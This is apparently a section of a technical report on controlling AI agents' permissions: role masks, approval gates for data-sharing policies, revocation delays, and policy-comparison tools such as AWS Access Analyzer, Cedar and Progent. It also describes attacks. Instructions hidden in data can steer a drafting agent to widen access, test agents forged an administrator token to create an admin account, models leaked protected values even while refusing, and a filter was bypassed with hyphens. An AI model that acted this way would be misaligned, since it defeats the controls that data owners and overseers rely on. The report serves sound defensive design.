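According to Chen, ServiceNow's role mask gives an agent running on a user's behalf only those of the user's roles that also appear in the mask. If a user can read tickets, edit records and manage accounts, and the mask lists only ticket reading, the agent can only read tickets. Adding a role that the user lacks gives the agent nothing, but if the mask includes the administrator role and the user later becomes an administrator, the agent gains that power too. Editing the mask can also give the agent back any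 role the user has, so that change deserves a review. Chen describes masks passing from workflows to agents and then to their skills, but doesn't specify what happens when one agent enlists another. Builders can also run an agent under a separate "AI user" account, whose roles may exceed those of the person using it. Switching to that account is a menu option, but it can greatly widen the agent's scope.

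Microsoft recommends a similar ceiling for Copilot Studio. An environment's administrator lists the approved connectors and actions, and the platform blocks everything else, even if an agent's own permissions expand. This also divides responsibility usefully, because the employee who builds an agent doesn't control the list. The list would not stop one agent from misusing another's approved email tool, so owners still have to check the connected-agents setting.

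### Finding the defaults that need attention

A company can correct a default setting only if somebody knows the company's rule and which setting is supposed to enforce it. *Governance posture*, published by the developer-tools company GitLab, matches GitLab's rules for sharing agents and "skills" (reusable instructions for an AI system) with the settings in Claude (Anthropic's AI system) and Glean (a workplace search and agent platform). Any GitLab employee may build an agent or skill and share it with colleagues, but making it available to the whole company requires an owner and a review.

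Glean's defaults already match the rule. Members can create agents and share them with individual colleagues, but they cannot publish them or share them with the whole company. GitLab therefore had nothing to change, though it still lists a task to confirm these settings in its own copy of Glean, since an administrator could have altered them. For Claude, the rule requires organisation-wide sharing to be off. GitLab also found that no Claude setting could enforce its rule on connectors, which link Claude to other systems. Connectors were either on or off for the entire organisation, so GitLab couldn't limit one to a single team. It relies instead on a named owner to decide what may be shared more widely.

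Applying the same exercise to the platforms in this section shows which defaults somebody only has to confirm and which somebody has to change.

| The company's rule | Platform | Default or available setting | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes an agent to the whole company without a review | Glean | Publishing is off | Confirm that it is still off |
| A connector serves only one team | Claude | One switch for the whole organisation | Appoint an owner, or leave the connector off |
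| No agent uses another without approval | Copilot Studio | Connections are on | Turn them off before publishing |
| No agent uses another without approval | Now Assist, as AppOmni tested it | Agents are discoverable and share a team | Separate the teams and restrict discovery |

GitLab's strongest control is its repository, rather than a setting in either product's administration screen. The repository holds skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, alongside the software they help to write. Employees submit changes to these skills for review, and the repository keeps the history. This works because the skills are text files, and a company can store a policy for bank balances in the same way.

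### What flags do well

Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute wait for a second signature would have cost it about $100 million. The firm needed a way to stop the router immediately, with clear instructions about when to use it, and the SEC faulted it for having neither. Sending the orders without the flag would presumably have kept Power Peg from starting, which the attempt to remove the new code failed to do. In an emergency, switching to a tested "off" setting is usually safer than changing software while it runs.

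Vendors are building such switches for agents. Techzine (2026) reported that ServiceNow was planning a kill switch for AI systems on its own platform and elsewhere. By September, the company was promoting a graduated response that takes account of an agent's permissions and the business process it supports, according to *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026). With a graduated response, a manufacturer that suspects a problem with its purchasing agent's balance checks can turn off only those and let the agent finish the orders it has already begun. If the only switch turned off the whole agent, staff might hesitate to use it during a working day.

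Flags also let a company release a new function gradually, starting with a small share of its work. Knight installed its code in stages, but the exchange's programme started on a single day, so all the servers apparently began receiving flagged orders that morning. A trial with a few orders would probably have exposed the fault. If the router had spread 20 orders evenly at random over eight servers, the chance of all of them missing the faulty one would have been (7/8)<sup>20</sup>, or about 7 percent. The trial could still have been expensive, since Knight lost an average of about $2 million for each customer order that reached Power Peg, but staff would have had far fewer orders to stop.

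The same approach fits an approved widening. The supplier might agree to let the purchasing agent read one account's balance before orders above a certain value. The manufacturer could then turn on the flag for one factory, check for a month whether the balances improve purchasing decisions, and extend it to the other factories without a new approval, because the policy already covers them. Microsoft similarly says that requiring a separate approval for every idea in early experiments can slow adoption. It suggests giving employees personal environments to build in, with stricter requirements before an agent moves into wider use.

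A gradual release mostly reveals faults that show up in normal work. Power Peg, for example, produced millions of unwanted trades as soon as it ran. But an unnecessary connection between two agents can sit unused through a month-long trial without causing an error, because no one has tried to misuse it yet. The manufacturer's trial could show whether the balance checks are useful, but someone would still have to examine what else the agent could reach.

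## Trade documents between companies: a tested design for approving policy changes

Lee and Lee designed an approval process for companies that exchange trade documents through agents. A person must approve every rule change, including changes to data labels, before it takes effect. They also tested which changes an automatic check would mark for closer review and which it would treat as routine. Lee and Lee both work for Korea Trade Network, a subsidiary of the Korea International Trade Association that operates the country's electronic trade platform, according to KED Global's *KTNET shows off logistics platform for tracking cargo, documents* (2022).

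### Certificates of origin and their agreements

A certificate of origin states which country a shipment's goods come from, which affects the tariff the importer pays. Cha's *Digital Certificate of Origin* lists China, Indonesia, Vietnam and India as countries with which Korea already exchanges electronic certificates. Lee and Lee's prototype is separate from those live exchanges. It is meant for a setting with thousands of small exporters, each with its own database format, and a few large companies that want to read the exporters' documents. Someone has to match each exporter's columns to a common format, and an agent could do most of the matching.

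The two companies first agree on their terms in ODRL (Open Digital Rights Language), a standard for writing permissions, prohibitions and duties that software can process. A duty is something the recipient must do in return for access, such as deleting the data after thirty days. A program called a connector then decides whether each transfer may go ahead, but it doesn't alter the contents. Exporters rely on the recipient to carry out the duties, because they can sue a company that breaks its contract. That protection is weaker when the recipient's agent can pass data to other agents the exporter has never heard of.

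In the test agreement, a buyer's main agent may read certificates only for customs clearance. It may also start sub-agents that each do part of the job. The agreement sorts a certificate's ten fields into three classes.

| Class | Fields | Main agent | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0, trade facts | Product code, country of origin, issue date, certificate number | May read all four | May read all four |
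| F1, commercial quantities | Quantity, gross weight, declared value | May read quantity and weight | No access |
| F2, identities | Exporter, consignee, producer | No access, and a duty to mask them | No access |

The consignee is the company that receives the goods. An exporter's list of consignees is therefore largely its customer list, and a competitor could use it to approach those customers.

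### An agent may draft a policy but not publish it

An agent inside the exporter's company reads the company's tables and drafts the column matching and the policy. The tables may contain text from outsiders, so a buyer could hide an instruction in a column name or a sample value. The drafting agent might follow that instruction and write terms that give the buyer's agents more access.

Lee and Lee argue that an agent may be subject to a policy but never its author. By "author" they mean whoever makes the policy binding, so an agent can still write every word of a draft. They examined four systems in which language models generate policies or data models, and none included a step for authorising the result. The systems' developers had measured only output quality. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend their own abilities, similarly lets an agent grant permissions to agents it creates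 but never to itself.

Lee and Lee's restriction works only if four conditions hold. The agent has no command for publishing, the publishing service requires proof of approval, and nothing the agent does can produce that proof. Every new agreement must also use the policy that the exporter has stored, whatever the buyer's agent requests. If all four hold, an agent cannot obtain a permission that nobody published.

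Lee and Lee tested only the fourth condition, in twelve negotiations between two connectors. When a buyer asked for wider terms, the exporter's connector sent back the published terms. But after the exporter widened its policy, a request that quoted the old, narrower offer received the wider terms. An approver should therefore consider everyone who can still negotiate under that policy, not just the company that asked for the change.

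The other three conditions depend on keeping agents away from the approval service, which may be harder than it sounds. Lee and Lee cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing agents without direct internet access. The agents exploited a flaw in a software package server they were allowed to use, turned a forged administrator token into a valid one, and created an administrator account. An agent that did the same to an approval service could approve its own drafts.

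### From a draft to a binding rule

Approvers see each draft as a list of differences from the published version. A first publication has no earlier version for comparison, so it always goes to two approvers, and a person must assign or confirm the class of every field. At this stage, someone could catch access that is too broad from the first day, as Drift's access to Cloudflare's support tickets seems to have been.

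A program that contains no language model then checks the list. It flags a draft that:

- adds a permission or loosens a condition on one;
- weakens a prohibition or a duty, or changes what a duty applies to;
- gives a permission to a new party;
- relaxes the limits on sub-agents.

If the program can't tell whether a change widens access, for example because someone split one rule into two, it flags the draft anyway. It also flags every change to a field's class, to the shared vocabulary or to the checking program itself. Otherwise, someone could first weaken the check and then submit the change they wanted.

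Flagged drafts need two approvers, and the rest go through ordinary human review. The system rejects any draft that contains actual business data, because the draft leaves the exporter's company. This filter is easy to get around. In the tests, it caught sensitive values copied exactly, but it missed them in two of five places when Lee and Lee replaced the spaces with hyphens.

Each reviewer may act on only a limited number of flagged drafts per period. The remaining drafts wait in a queue, and the system publishes the queue's length so that managers can see when the company needs more reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers might simply approve drafts faster. The limit gives reviewers time to read carefully, but it doesn't ensure that they do.

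When the approvers agree, a separate service issues an approval that works once, expires soon and matches only the exact text they saw. The service also logs who approved the change. European payment rules are similar. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a bank may accept a payment code only once, and any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

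An exact match protects the approver only if the screen shows what the software will enforce. Lee and Lee acknowledge that what a reader sees can differ from what a program processes for some text, and that matching the approved text does not solve this. The payment rules require banks to protect the information they show customers during approval. A company that builds an approval screen for agent policies should do the same, preferably by generating the screen from the policy version that the decision point will use.

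### Relabelling one field

Suppose a draft moves the consignee field from F2, the most protected class, to F0, the least protected. The draft doesn't add a permission or remove a prohibition, and the policy still requires F2 fields to be masked. But a sub-agent looking up a consignee's risk rating could now read the consignee's name, which it couldn't do before the change.

Lee and Lee found that this one change permits 80 requests the policy previously denied. The figure counts the possible combinations of fields in one request. The main agent could already read six fields, so there are 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, new requests that ask for the consignee along with some, all or none of those six. Sub-agents could read four fields, which adds 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. If the draft moves the consignee only to F1, the sub-agents gain nothing and the total is 64.

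The change newly permits only 80 of the 344,512 requests that Lee and Lee tested, but all 80 reveal the customer's name. A company that ranked changes by the number of newly permitted requests would put this one near the bottom, so an approver needs to see which data a change exposes as well as how many requests it allows.

The masking duty also shrinks from three fields to two. Masking still runs on every request and the log still records that it ran, so an auditor who checked only whether masking had taken place would miss the reduction.

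One relabelling can also affect many agreements. In the running example, the supplier might have agreements with forty customers, each permitting "trade" fields. Adding a line to the manufacturer's policy lets one customer read the bank balance, while relabelling the balance as "trade" lets all forty read it. Lee and Lee therefore want a central registry to hold the classes. Any change would go to two approvers, and the system would list every agreement that depends on the relabelled field so that those agreements could be reviewed again. They have not built the registry, although their test program simulates one.

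Some companies can already restrict relabelling within their own systems. In an example from Microsoft, a rule hides phone numbers unless the table has the label "sensitivity=low" or the user belongs to a compliance group. Anyone who can set that label can expose the numbers. Databricks, a data platform company, lets customers limit who may assign such labels and which values are allowed. AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* explains how to let only administrators change a label that controls access. Restricting relabelling to administrators helps, but one administrator can still make a mistake, and the customers or suppliers whose agreements use the label may never hear about it.

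Lee and Lee also flag moves to a more protected class, because these can widen access. If a customs office has permission to read F2 fields, moving the declared value up to F2 gives the office that field. A check that looks only for downgrades can also miss changes between labels that it ranks equally. Boofy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum (*Justification not triggered when downgrading between sublabels under same parent label*) why Microsoft's labelling software had not requested a reason for such a change. Another user replied that the software treats a move between two sub-labels of the same parent as a sideways move. The reply is not official documentation, but it describes an easy mistake in designing a check.

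### Ninety edits

For the main experiment, Lee and Lee generated 90 edits to the test agreement and worked out how each one affected every request in a fixed set. The set combines seven parties, eight purposes and eight kinds of action. Two of the actions reveal a fixed amount of data, while each of the other six allows 1,025 selections of fields, giving 7 × 8 × (2 + 6 × 1,025), or 344,512 requests. They settled the rules, the programs and the analysis before generating the edits because an audit of their earlier test had found serious faults, including "widening" edits that did not widen anything.

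Of the 90 edits, 75 changed what the policy permitted or weakened a duty. Lee and Lee then tried two versions of the check on the policy text. Under the narrow version, the conditions are literal, so "removes a prohibition" means deleting one. The broad version covers any weakening. The table shows how many of the 75 edits each version missed when applied to the policy text alone.

| Type of edit | Edits | Edits with an effect | Missed by the narrow version | Missed by the broad version |
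|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a permission | 15 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen a condition | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove or narrow a prohibition | 24 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Remove, disable or narrow a duty | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Change who receives a permission | 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Relax the limits on sub-agents | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Move a field to a less protected class | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 75 | 39 | 6 |

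Both versions missed all six relabellings because the policy text did not change. A formal comparison of the policy texts before and after would miss them for the same reason. An added rule that flags every class change caught all six.

The narrow version also missed 33 of the 69 text edits that had an effect. For example, the agreement forbids the main agent from reading the declared value. If someone rewrites that ban to exclude customs clearance, the agent can read the value, but the narrow version passes the draft because the ban still exists. A company writing its own checks could easily make this mistake, because people tend to describe a dangerous change by its most obvious form.

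The broad version missed none of the 69, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect, compared with two for the narrow version. One such edit might let sub-agents read whole documents when the agreement allows even the main agent to read only separate fields. Reviewing these edits may still be useful, because this one could matter if someone later gives the main agent access to whole documents. Lee and Lee tested each edit separately, so they don't know how often such combinations arise.

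Together with the rule on class changes, the broad version flagged all 90 edits, but the experiment contained no ordinary narrowings or harmless corrections for the check to let through. A program that sent every draft to two approvers would have done equally well. The results are good evidence about what the narrow version and the text-only check miss, but they give little indication of how well the broad version would separate dangerous drafts from routine ones.

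Lee and Lee also constructed the edits, so the counts don't show how often companies make such changes. No human reviewers took part, and the experiment counts a flagged edit as a success once it goes to review, whether or not a reviewer would have noticed the problem. Lee and Lee ran the tests on their own model of the rules because the connector they used, the open-source Eclipse Dataspace Components, doesn't yet accept rules about individual fields, purposes and sub-agents. These limits matter less for the relabelling result, which follows directly from how the rules refer to classes. One example is enough to show that a text-only check cannot catch relabelling.

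### How many reviewers the design needs

Lee and Lee could not tell from the 90 edits how much work the check creates for reviewers, so they used their earlier set of 380 drafts. The narrow check of policy text flagged 140 of these (36.8 percent). With the rules on classes and vocabulary added, it flagged 270 (71.1 percent), and the system automatically rejected another 50 for containing data. Nobody has measured reviewers' workload under the broad version.

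Real companies would probably see much lower rates, because 290 of the 380 drafts were simulated attacks. Lee and Lee estimate that if 99 percent of drafts were legitimate and 2 percent of those changed a class, the share needing two approvers would rise from 0.5 to 2.8 percent. The relative increase would be larger than in the test, but it would add much less work. Among the 90 legitimate drafts in the test, the check flagged all 30 that moved a field to a more protected class and none of the other 60.

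Those 30 drafts show a drawback of flagging changes in both directions. A supplier that discovers a wrongly labelled field wants to protect it immediately, but the design makes the correction wait for two people. The supplier would do better to prohibit access to the field first, which the check doesn't flag, and then correct the label. The prohibition still needs ordinary approval, so the supplier would also want an emergency switch.

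A central team of reviewers can keep up as long as

*N* × *d* × [*f* + (1 − *f*) × *e*] ≤ *K* × *C*

where *N* is the number of companies, *d* the number of drafts each submits per period, *f* the share that are first publications, *e* the share of the other drafts that the check flags, *K* the number of reviewers, and *C* the number of drafts each can review per period.

Suppose 1,000 companies submit an average of 0.2 drafts each, or 200 in total, and each reviewer can handle 20. If 5 percent are first publications, those require ten reviews. At a flag rate of 71.1 percent, the other 190 drafts require about 135 more. The 145 reviews require a little over seven reviewers, or one per 138 companies. If all 200 drafts are first publications, the team needs ten reviewers, or one per 100 companies. If every draft is a first publication and each company submits one, the team needs 50 reviewers,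 or one per 20 companies. Lee and Lee therefore give a range of one reviewer per 20 to 138 companies.

The formula counts each flagged draft once, although the design sends it to two approvers. If both have to read it, the team must be twice as large, or one reviewer per 10 to 69 companies. The formula also leaves out ordinary review of unflagged drafts. At the 2.8 percent flag rate, with first publications making up 5 percent of drafts, one reviewer could handle the flagged drafts of about 1,300 companies at the lowest draft rate, or about 650 if two people read each draft. In the early years of a trade network, most drafts would be first publications, so the flag rate would hardly affect the number of reviewers. The network would need a large team at the start and a much smaller one later.

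One company could also block the queue by submitting large numbers of harmless drafts. Lee and Lee simulated this and found that with a quota for each company, reviewers completed 7,116 drafts from other companies, up from 3,340. The quota didn't increase the team's total capacity.

Alternatively, each company could review changes to its own policies and send the central team only changes to classes, the shared vocabulary or the checking program. How much this helps depends on how common those changes are. At 0.6 drafts per company, three central reviewers could serve 5,000 companies if 2 percent of drafts needed central review, but only 292 if 34 percent did, as in the earlier set. With the same check, three reviewers handling everything centrally could serve about 100 to 140. Lee and Lee have no data on what share of drafts needs central review in a real network.

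Local review also leaves the decision to the company that owns the data and would suffer from a leak, which in the running example is the supplier. The supplier has too few agreements to overload its reviewers, but it would still need two people who understand the policy well enough to approve a flagged change. A small exporter may not have them, and might have to pay an outside reviewer or share one with other exporters.

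### What the approved rule protects

An approved duty is useful only if software carries it out. Lee and Lee implemented the duty to mask F2 fields as a filter between the certificate database and the agent, and compared it with a prompt instruction not to disclose those fields. The protected values reached the model in all 105 test cases with only the instruction, and in none with the filter.

That comparison mostly confirms how the two methods work, since an instruction can't remove data that the software has already sent to the model. The difference matters because models sometimes reveal data they have received. In a separate test, Lee and Lee tried to make models reveal such values and succeeded in 52 of 895 attempts. In 27 of those, the model refused the request but quoted the protected value in its refusal.

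The filter failed when the protected value appeared outside its own field, such as a consignee's name in a free-text remark. In all seven cases where the researchers could detect the value, the filter let it through. Cloudflare's support tickets had the same weakness. A company that approves access to "trade facts" should therefore check whether they include comment boxes or scanned documents, and leave those out unless the agent needs them.

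The design also doesn't control what agents tell each other. The main agent can copy a field it is allowed to read into a message to a sub-agent that isn't allowed to read it. It can also combine several permitted requests to learn something that the exporter meant to keep private. Lee and Lee think such combinations are probably the most important threat they leave unsolved, because planning agents work by breaking a goal into permitted steps.

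### How long a revoked permission keeps working

When a company revokes an agreement, the agent keeps its access until the software that handles its requests detects the revocation. Lee and Lee measured this delay in a test system. Checking the agreement and the revocation list before every request added about 20 milliseconds each time, or about one second over a 50-step task. To save that time, software can cache an "allow" decision, storing it and reusing it for a few seconds.

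| Method | Time until the first refusal | Requests allowed after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Check revocations before every request | 0.034 seconds | 0 |
| Reuse a decision for 5 seconds | About 5 seconds | 99 |
| Reuse a decision for 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | 591 |
| Check only the agreement before every request | No refusal in 30 seconds | 439 |

The last method failed because the connector stores revocations in a separate register. The agreement still looked valid after the company revoked it, so checking it more often would not have helped. A company can find this kind of error by revoking a test agreement and timing how long the agent keeps its access.

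Lee and Lee consider an extra second over 50 steps a real drawback, and it might be for a fast automated process. But a language model often spends several seconds on a single step, so the delay would be barely noticeable for most agents. Checking every request seems clearly worth the delay for bank balances, though a cache might be acceptable for public product codes.

Delays in widely used systems can be much longer. Microsoft says access tokens for its business services last an hour by default. A newer method, continuous access evaluation, lets some services reject a token earlier, for instance when an administrator disables an account. Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes. An agent working at the pace of Lee and Lee's test client, about 20 requests a second, could make about 18,000 requests in that time. Changes to access policies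 and group memberships can take up to a day to take effect, unless an administrator also ends the user's sessions. An administrator who removes a permission and sees the new setting may therefore wrongly assume that the access has stopped.

Revocation in Lee and Lee's design is also all or nothing, because revoking an agreement cuts off the main agent and all its sub-agents. To stop only one suspicious sub-agent, the companies have to amend the agreement, which makes a quick, limited response difficult. Staff might hesitate to stop a whole day's customs work because of one doubtful request.

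### Naming the company and naming the approver

The International Data Spaces Association, which develops standards for data sharing between companies, favours a different design. *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes a credential that links each agent to the organisation legally liable for it. The credential also names the agent's model, permitted tools and purpose. The connector checks these details before any exchange begins, and sub-agents inherit the purpose limits.

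Lee and Lee object that this creates two authorities, the credential check and the policy check, which can disagree. They prefer to keep all permissions in the agreement and evaluate them at every request. That would make it easier to find out why the system allowed something, but an approval record shows only which person at the supplier approved access to the balances. After a leak, the supplier would also want to know which company answers for the agent that read the balances, which the credential shows. The supplier could use the credential for identity and the agreement for permissions.

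The association's negotiation agents can propose and counter terms, but a human approves the final agreement. In a pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan, two agents took about 80 seconds to negotiate a data trade and reached agreement about 95 percent of the time. At that pace, one pair could reach more than 300 agreements in an eight-hour day, far more than one person could read carefully. Companies could reduce this work by approving standard terms once and reviewing only the agreements that differ from them. Turkmayali notes that there is still no agreed specification for how a company declares what it has delegated to an agent.

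### When the drafter is an engineer

In Lee and Lee's design an agent drafts the changes, whereas in the running example an engineer wants to widen access. The results on edits should apply to both cases, because the test program compares the rules before and after a change, regardless of who wrote it.

The publishing rule, however, stops only agents from publishing, so an engineer could draft a change and approve it alone. A company that applies the design to its staff has to add separation of duties.

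The company also has to block other ways of changing a label, which Lee and Lee's drafting agent never had. Engineers often have administrator access to the database where the labels are stored. If they can edit a label there, the change takes effect without a draft, a flag or an approval. The company would need to remove that access from everyday accounts and keep an emergency account whose use alerts someone else.

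An engineer, unlike an agent, can ask a colleague to sign as a favour, and the two may have approved each other's work for years. But an engineer can also explain why the purchasing team needs the balances and answer for that explanation later. An agent's stated reason is weaker evidence, since it may come from an instruction hidden in the data. Engineers probably also write fewer drafts than agents, so the estimates of reviewer numbers are likely too high for a company where only people propose changes.

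Many engineers will ask an agent to write the draft and then submit it under their own name. This brings back the risk that hidden instructions in the material the agent read will change the draft, but the record shows only a human author. The approval record should name both the agent and the engineer and list what the agent read, so that approvers know to check for changes the engineer never asked for.

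## Proving whether a new policy allows more: AWS Access Analyzer and Progent

Lee and Lee could measure the exact effect of each edit because they had fixed the list of requests in advance. A real request can contain any amount, date or piece of text, so nobody can list every possible request. A type of program called an SMT solver can compare two policies without such a list. AWS sells such a comparison for its cloud permissions, and Progent, a research system, uses one to decide which changes to an agent's permissions need approval.

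### The test for a widening

Let A(*P*) be the set of requests that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ widens *P* if at least one request is in A(*P*′) but not in A(*P*). If no such request exists, then A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*), so the new policy allows nothing the old one refused.

The test does not depend on how many requests each policy allows. If an engineer removes fifty permissions and adds one, the new policy is much smaller but still counts as a widening, because an agent can now do something the old policy prevented.

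Suppose the manufacturer in the running example has a purchasing agent and an accounts agent. Each might try to read or change the supplier's orders, invoices or bank balances. Two agents, three data types and two actions make twelve possible requests, and the old policy allows four of them. The engineer then adds a rule to let the purchasing agent read balances but forgets to name the agent, so the rule applies to both.

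| Request | Orders | Invoices | Bank balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent reads | Both policies allow | Both policies allow | Only the new policy allows |
| Purchasing agent changes | Both policies allow | Neither allows | Neither allows |
| Accounts agent reads | Neither allows | Both policies allow | Only the new policy allows |
| Accounts agent changes | Neither allows | Neither allows | Neither allows |

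The new policy allows six requests, including two that the old policy did not. It lets the purchasing agent read bank balances, as the engineer wanted, but it also lets the accounts agent read them, which nobody asked for.

### How a solver finds the added requests

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. To compare two policies, a program gives the solver two conditions: the new policy allows a request, and the old policy refuses it.

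In the example, the new policy allows a request if the old policy did, or if the action is "read" and the data type is "bank balances". The old policy must refuse the request, so the solver can discard the first case. That leaves reads of bank balances by either agent. No old rule allows those, so the solver returns one of them, such as a read by the purchasing agent.

The program can then exclude that request and run the solver again, which produces the accounts agent's request. On the third run, with both requests excluded, no request can meet all the conditions, which proves that the list of two is complete.

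A person could find both requests by looking at the table. The solver becomes useful when requests contain numbers or text. If the old policy lets the purchasing agent place orders below $10,000 and the new one raises the limit to $12,000, the solver looks for an amount that is at least $10,000 and below $12,000, and finds one. If the new limit were $8,000, it would look for an amount that is at least $10,000 and below $8,000. No such amount exists, so the solver can rule out a widening for every possible amount without trying any of them.

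A single example of a newly allowed request can mislead an approver. "An order for $10,000" sounds trivial, but the example would be the same if the new limit were $10 million. An approval screen should therefore show the whole range of requests that the change adds.

### Access Analyzer as a gate before deployment

AWS customers write IAM (Identity and Access Management) policies to control which people and programs can use which cloud resources. These policies can limit which files and databases an agent running on AWS can reach. IAM Access Analyzer can check whether a new version of a policy grants access that the old version did not.

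According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the check takes the existing policy, the new policy and the policy type. An identity policy grants permissions to a user or role, while a resource policy is attached to something like a storage area. The result is "PASS" if the new policy allows no new access and "FAIL" if it "might allow new access". It says "might" because the solvers occasionally can't reach an answer. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check then fails the policy. Lee and Lee's program similarly flags a change it can't classify.

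In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop a virtual server only if the server's owner label matches their username. The new version leaves out that condition. It lists no new actions, but it fails the check because users may now be able to stop other people's servers.

The same guide shows how to run the check before accepting a change. When a developer proposes a change to the code repository, a program compares the policy with a reference version. If the policy allows more than the reference, the program comments on the proposal, and the team can use the comment to decide whether to accept the change.

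The result depends on which policy the change is compared with. AWS's example uses a fixed policy that sets the maximum anyone may grant. Suppose the manufacturer's maximum includes reading balances. The engineer's change would pass, even though no agent could read balances the day before. Comparing the change with the policy currently in force would catch it. The manufacturer could use both comparisons, rejecting anything above the maximum and sending any other widening to a second person.

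AWS also notes that reference policies typically allow actions broadly in one statement and deny the dangerous ones in another. Any permission that nobody thought to deny will therefore pass the check. In the guide, the reference policy is stored in a storage area, and changes to it need at least as much review as changes to an ordinary policy.

The check is also easy to skip. In AWS's web editor, the check is optional and AWS charges for each use, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. The person editing the policy then saves it on a separate page. A company that wants to enforce the check has to run it automatically and stop engineers from editing live policies directly.

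It also has to decide what happens when a policy fails the check. In AWS's November 2023 announcement of the feature, *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*, developers can revise a failed policy before deployment. That suits an accidental widening, such as the missing agent name. But an engineer with a good reason to read balances needs someone else to approve the flagged change, and the approval record should include both versions of the policy and the result of the check.

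### What Access Analyzer cannot judge

Access Analyzer uses only the policies it receives. AWS gives the example of organisations, which are groups of accounts that a customer manages together. The check can't determine whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. If the old policy allows access for a whole organisation and the new one allows it for only a single account within it, the check can't confirm that the new policy is narrower, although a person who knows the membership can.

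A failed check also reports only one statement that grants new access at a time, even if there are several. AWS recommends fixing that statement and running the check again. An approver who wants to accept the wider access has no reason to fix the first statement, and so could easily miss the others. To find them all, the company would have to test each changed statement separately or use a tool that reports all the differences.

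Comparing a new policy with the previous version has a practical advantage, because the engineer doesn't need to know in advance that bank balances are sensitive. AWS built the check on Zelkova, its earlier tool for answering questions about policies. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* (Backes et al.) reports that Zelkova's users struggled to work out which properties mattered to them and to express those as formal questions.

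### Cedar's comparison tool and AgentCore

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for writing access policies. In June 2025, AWS released a toolkit for analysing Cedar policies, which it describes in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. For each action, the toolkit reports one of four results.

| Result | Does the new policy refuse anything the old one allowed? | Does it allow anything the old one refused? | Widening? |
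|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | No | No | No |
| Less permissive | Yes | No | No |
| More permissive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incomparable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company should treat an "incomparable" result as a widening, even though the word sounds like a technical failure. If a gate stopped only "more permissive" changes, someone could easily get around it by adding a permission and removing an unneeded one for the same action, which would turn the result into "incomparable".

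Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, and AWS has proved mathematically that Cedar's toolkit translates policies into logic correctly. If the toolkit reports that a new policy allows more, at least one newly allowed request exists. Access Analyzer, by contrast, sometimes fails a policy because it can't determine whether the policy allows more.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an edit that people could misread. A shop's agent may give bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An edit then limits this exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though adding a condition looks like tightening the rule. The toolkit reports the new policy as "more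 permissive". Lee and Lee's narrow check missed edits of this kind because the prohibition was still in the text.

However, comparing allowed requests can miss a weakened duty. If the new policy allows the same requests but with less masking, the result would still be "equivalent". A company that attaches duties to its permissions has to compare the duties separately.

AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents. The policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the policies and blocks anything they don't permit. It also hides tools the agent could never use under the current policies.

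AgentCore analyses policies automatically, but mainly to find mistakes. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the service checks each new or changed policy together with all the existing ones for problems such as a rule that permits everything or one whose conditions contradict each other. In May 2026, AWS described the comparison of old and new policies as a separate command-line tool and didn't list it among AgentCore's automatic checks. The engineer's rule about balances contains no contradiction, so it would probably pass those checks. A customer who wants to catch it has to add the comparison to the approval process. This may take some development work, because AWS offers the tool as a reference implementation for learning and early trials.

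Two of AgentCore's settings can also stop a policy from being enforced without changing its rules. AWS's *PolicyEngine* describes a log-only mode, in which the service records what it would have decided but doesn't block anything. AWS offers the same mode for a single policy. This is a sensible way to test a new rule. But if someone switches an existing prohibition to log-only, every request that only that prohibition blocked will get through, and a comparison of the policy text before and after the switch would report "equivalent". Similar configuration flags caused trouble in Copilot Studio and ServiceNow, and a company should require approval for changing this one.

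AgentCore's newer rules are harder to compare. Since June 2026, policies can include content filters, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A rule might block a message if a filter's confidence that it contains violence is above 70 percent. A solver could treat the confidence as an unknown number and prove that raising the threshold to 90 percent allows more. It couldn't predict which messages will score 80 percent, or detect that a new version of the filter scores the same messages differently. In August, AWS added rules about sequences of actions, written in a new language, Dogwood, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. If a rule prevents an agent from sending messages after it has read a balance, a comparison has to search for a newly allowed sequence, because each request may be acceptable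 by itself.

### Progent: comparing policies during a task

Access Analyzer and Cedar's toolkit suit policies that people edit occasionally. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test while an agent is working. A language model writes a policy for each task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may pass to it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

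In Progent's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages. An SMT solver finds that the proposed policy would allow calls that the first did not. Progent calls such an update an expansion and requires explicit approval.

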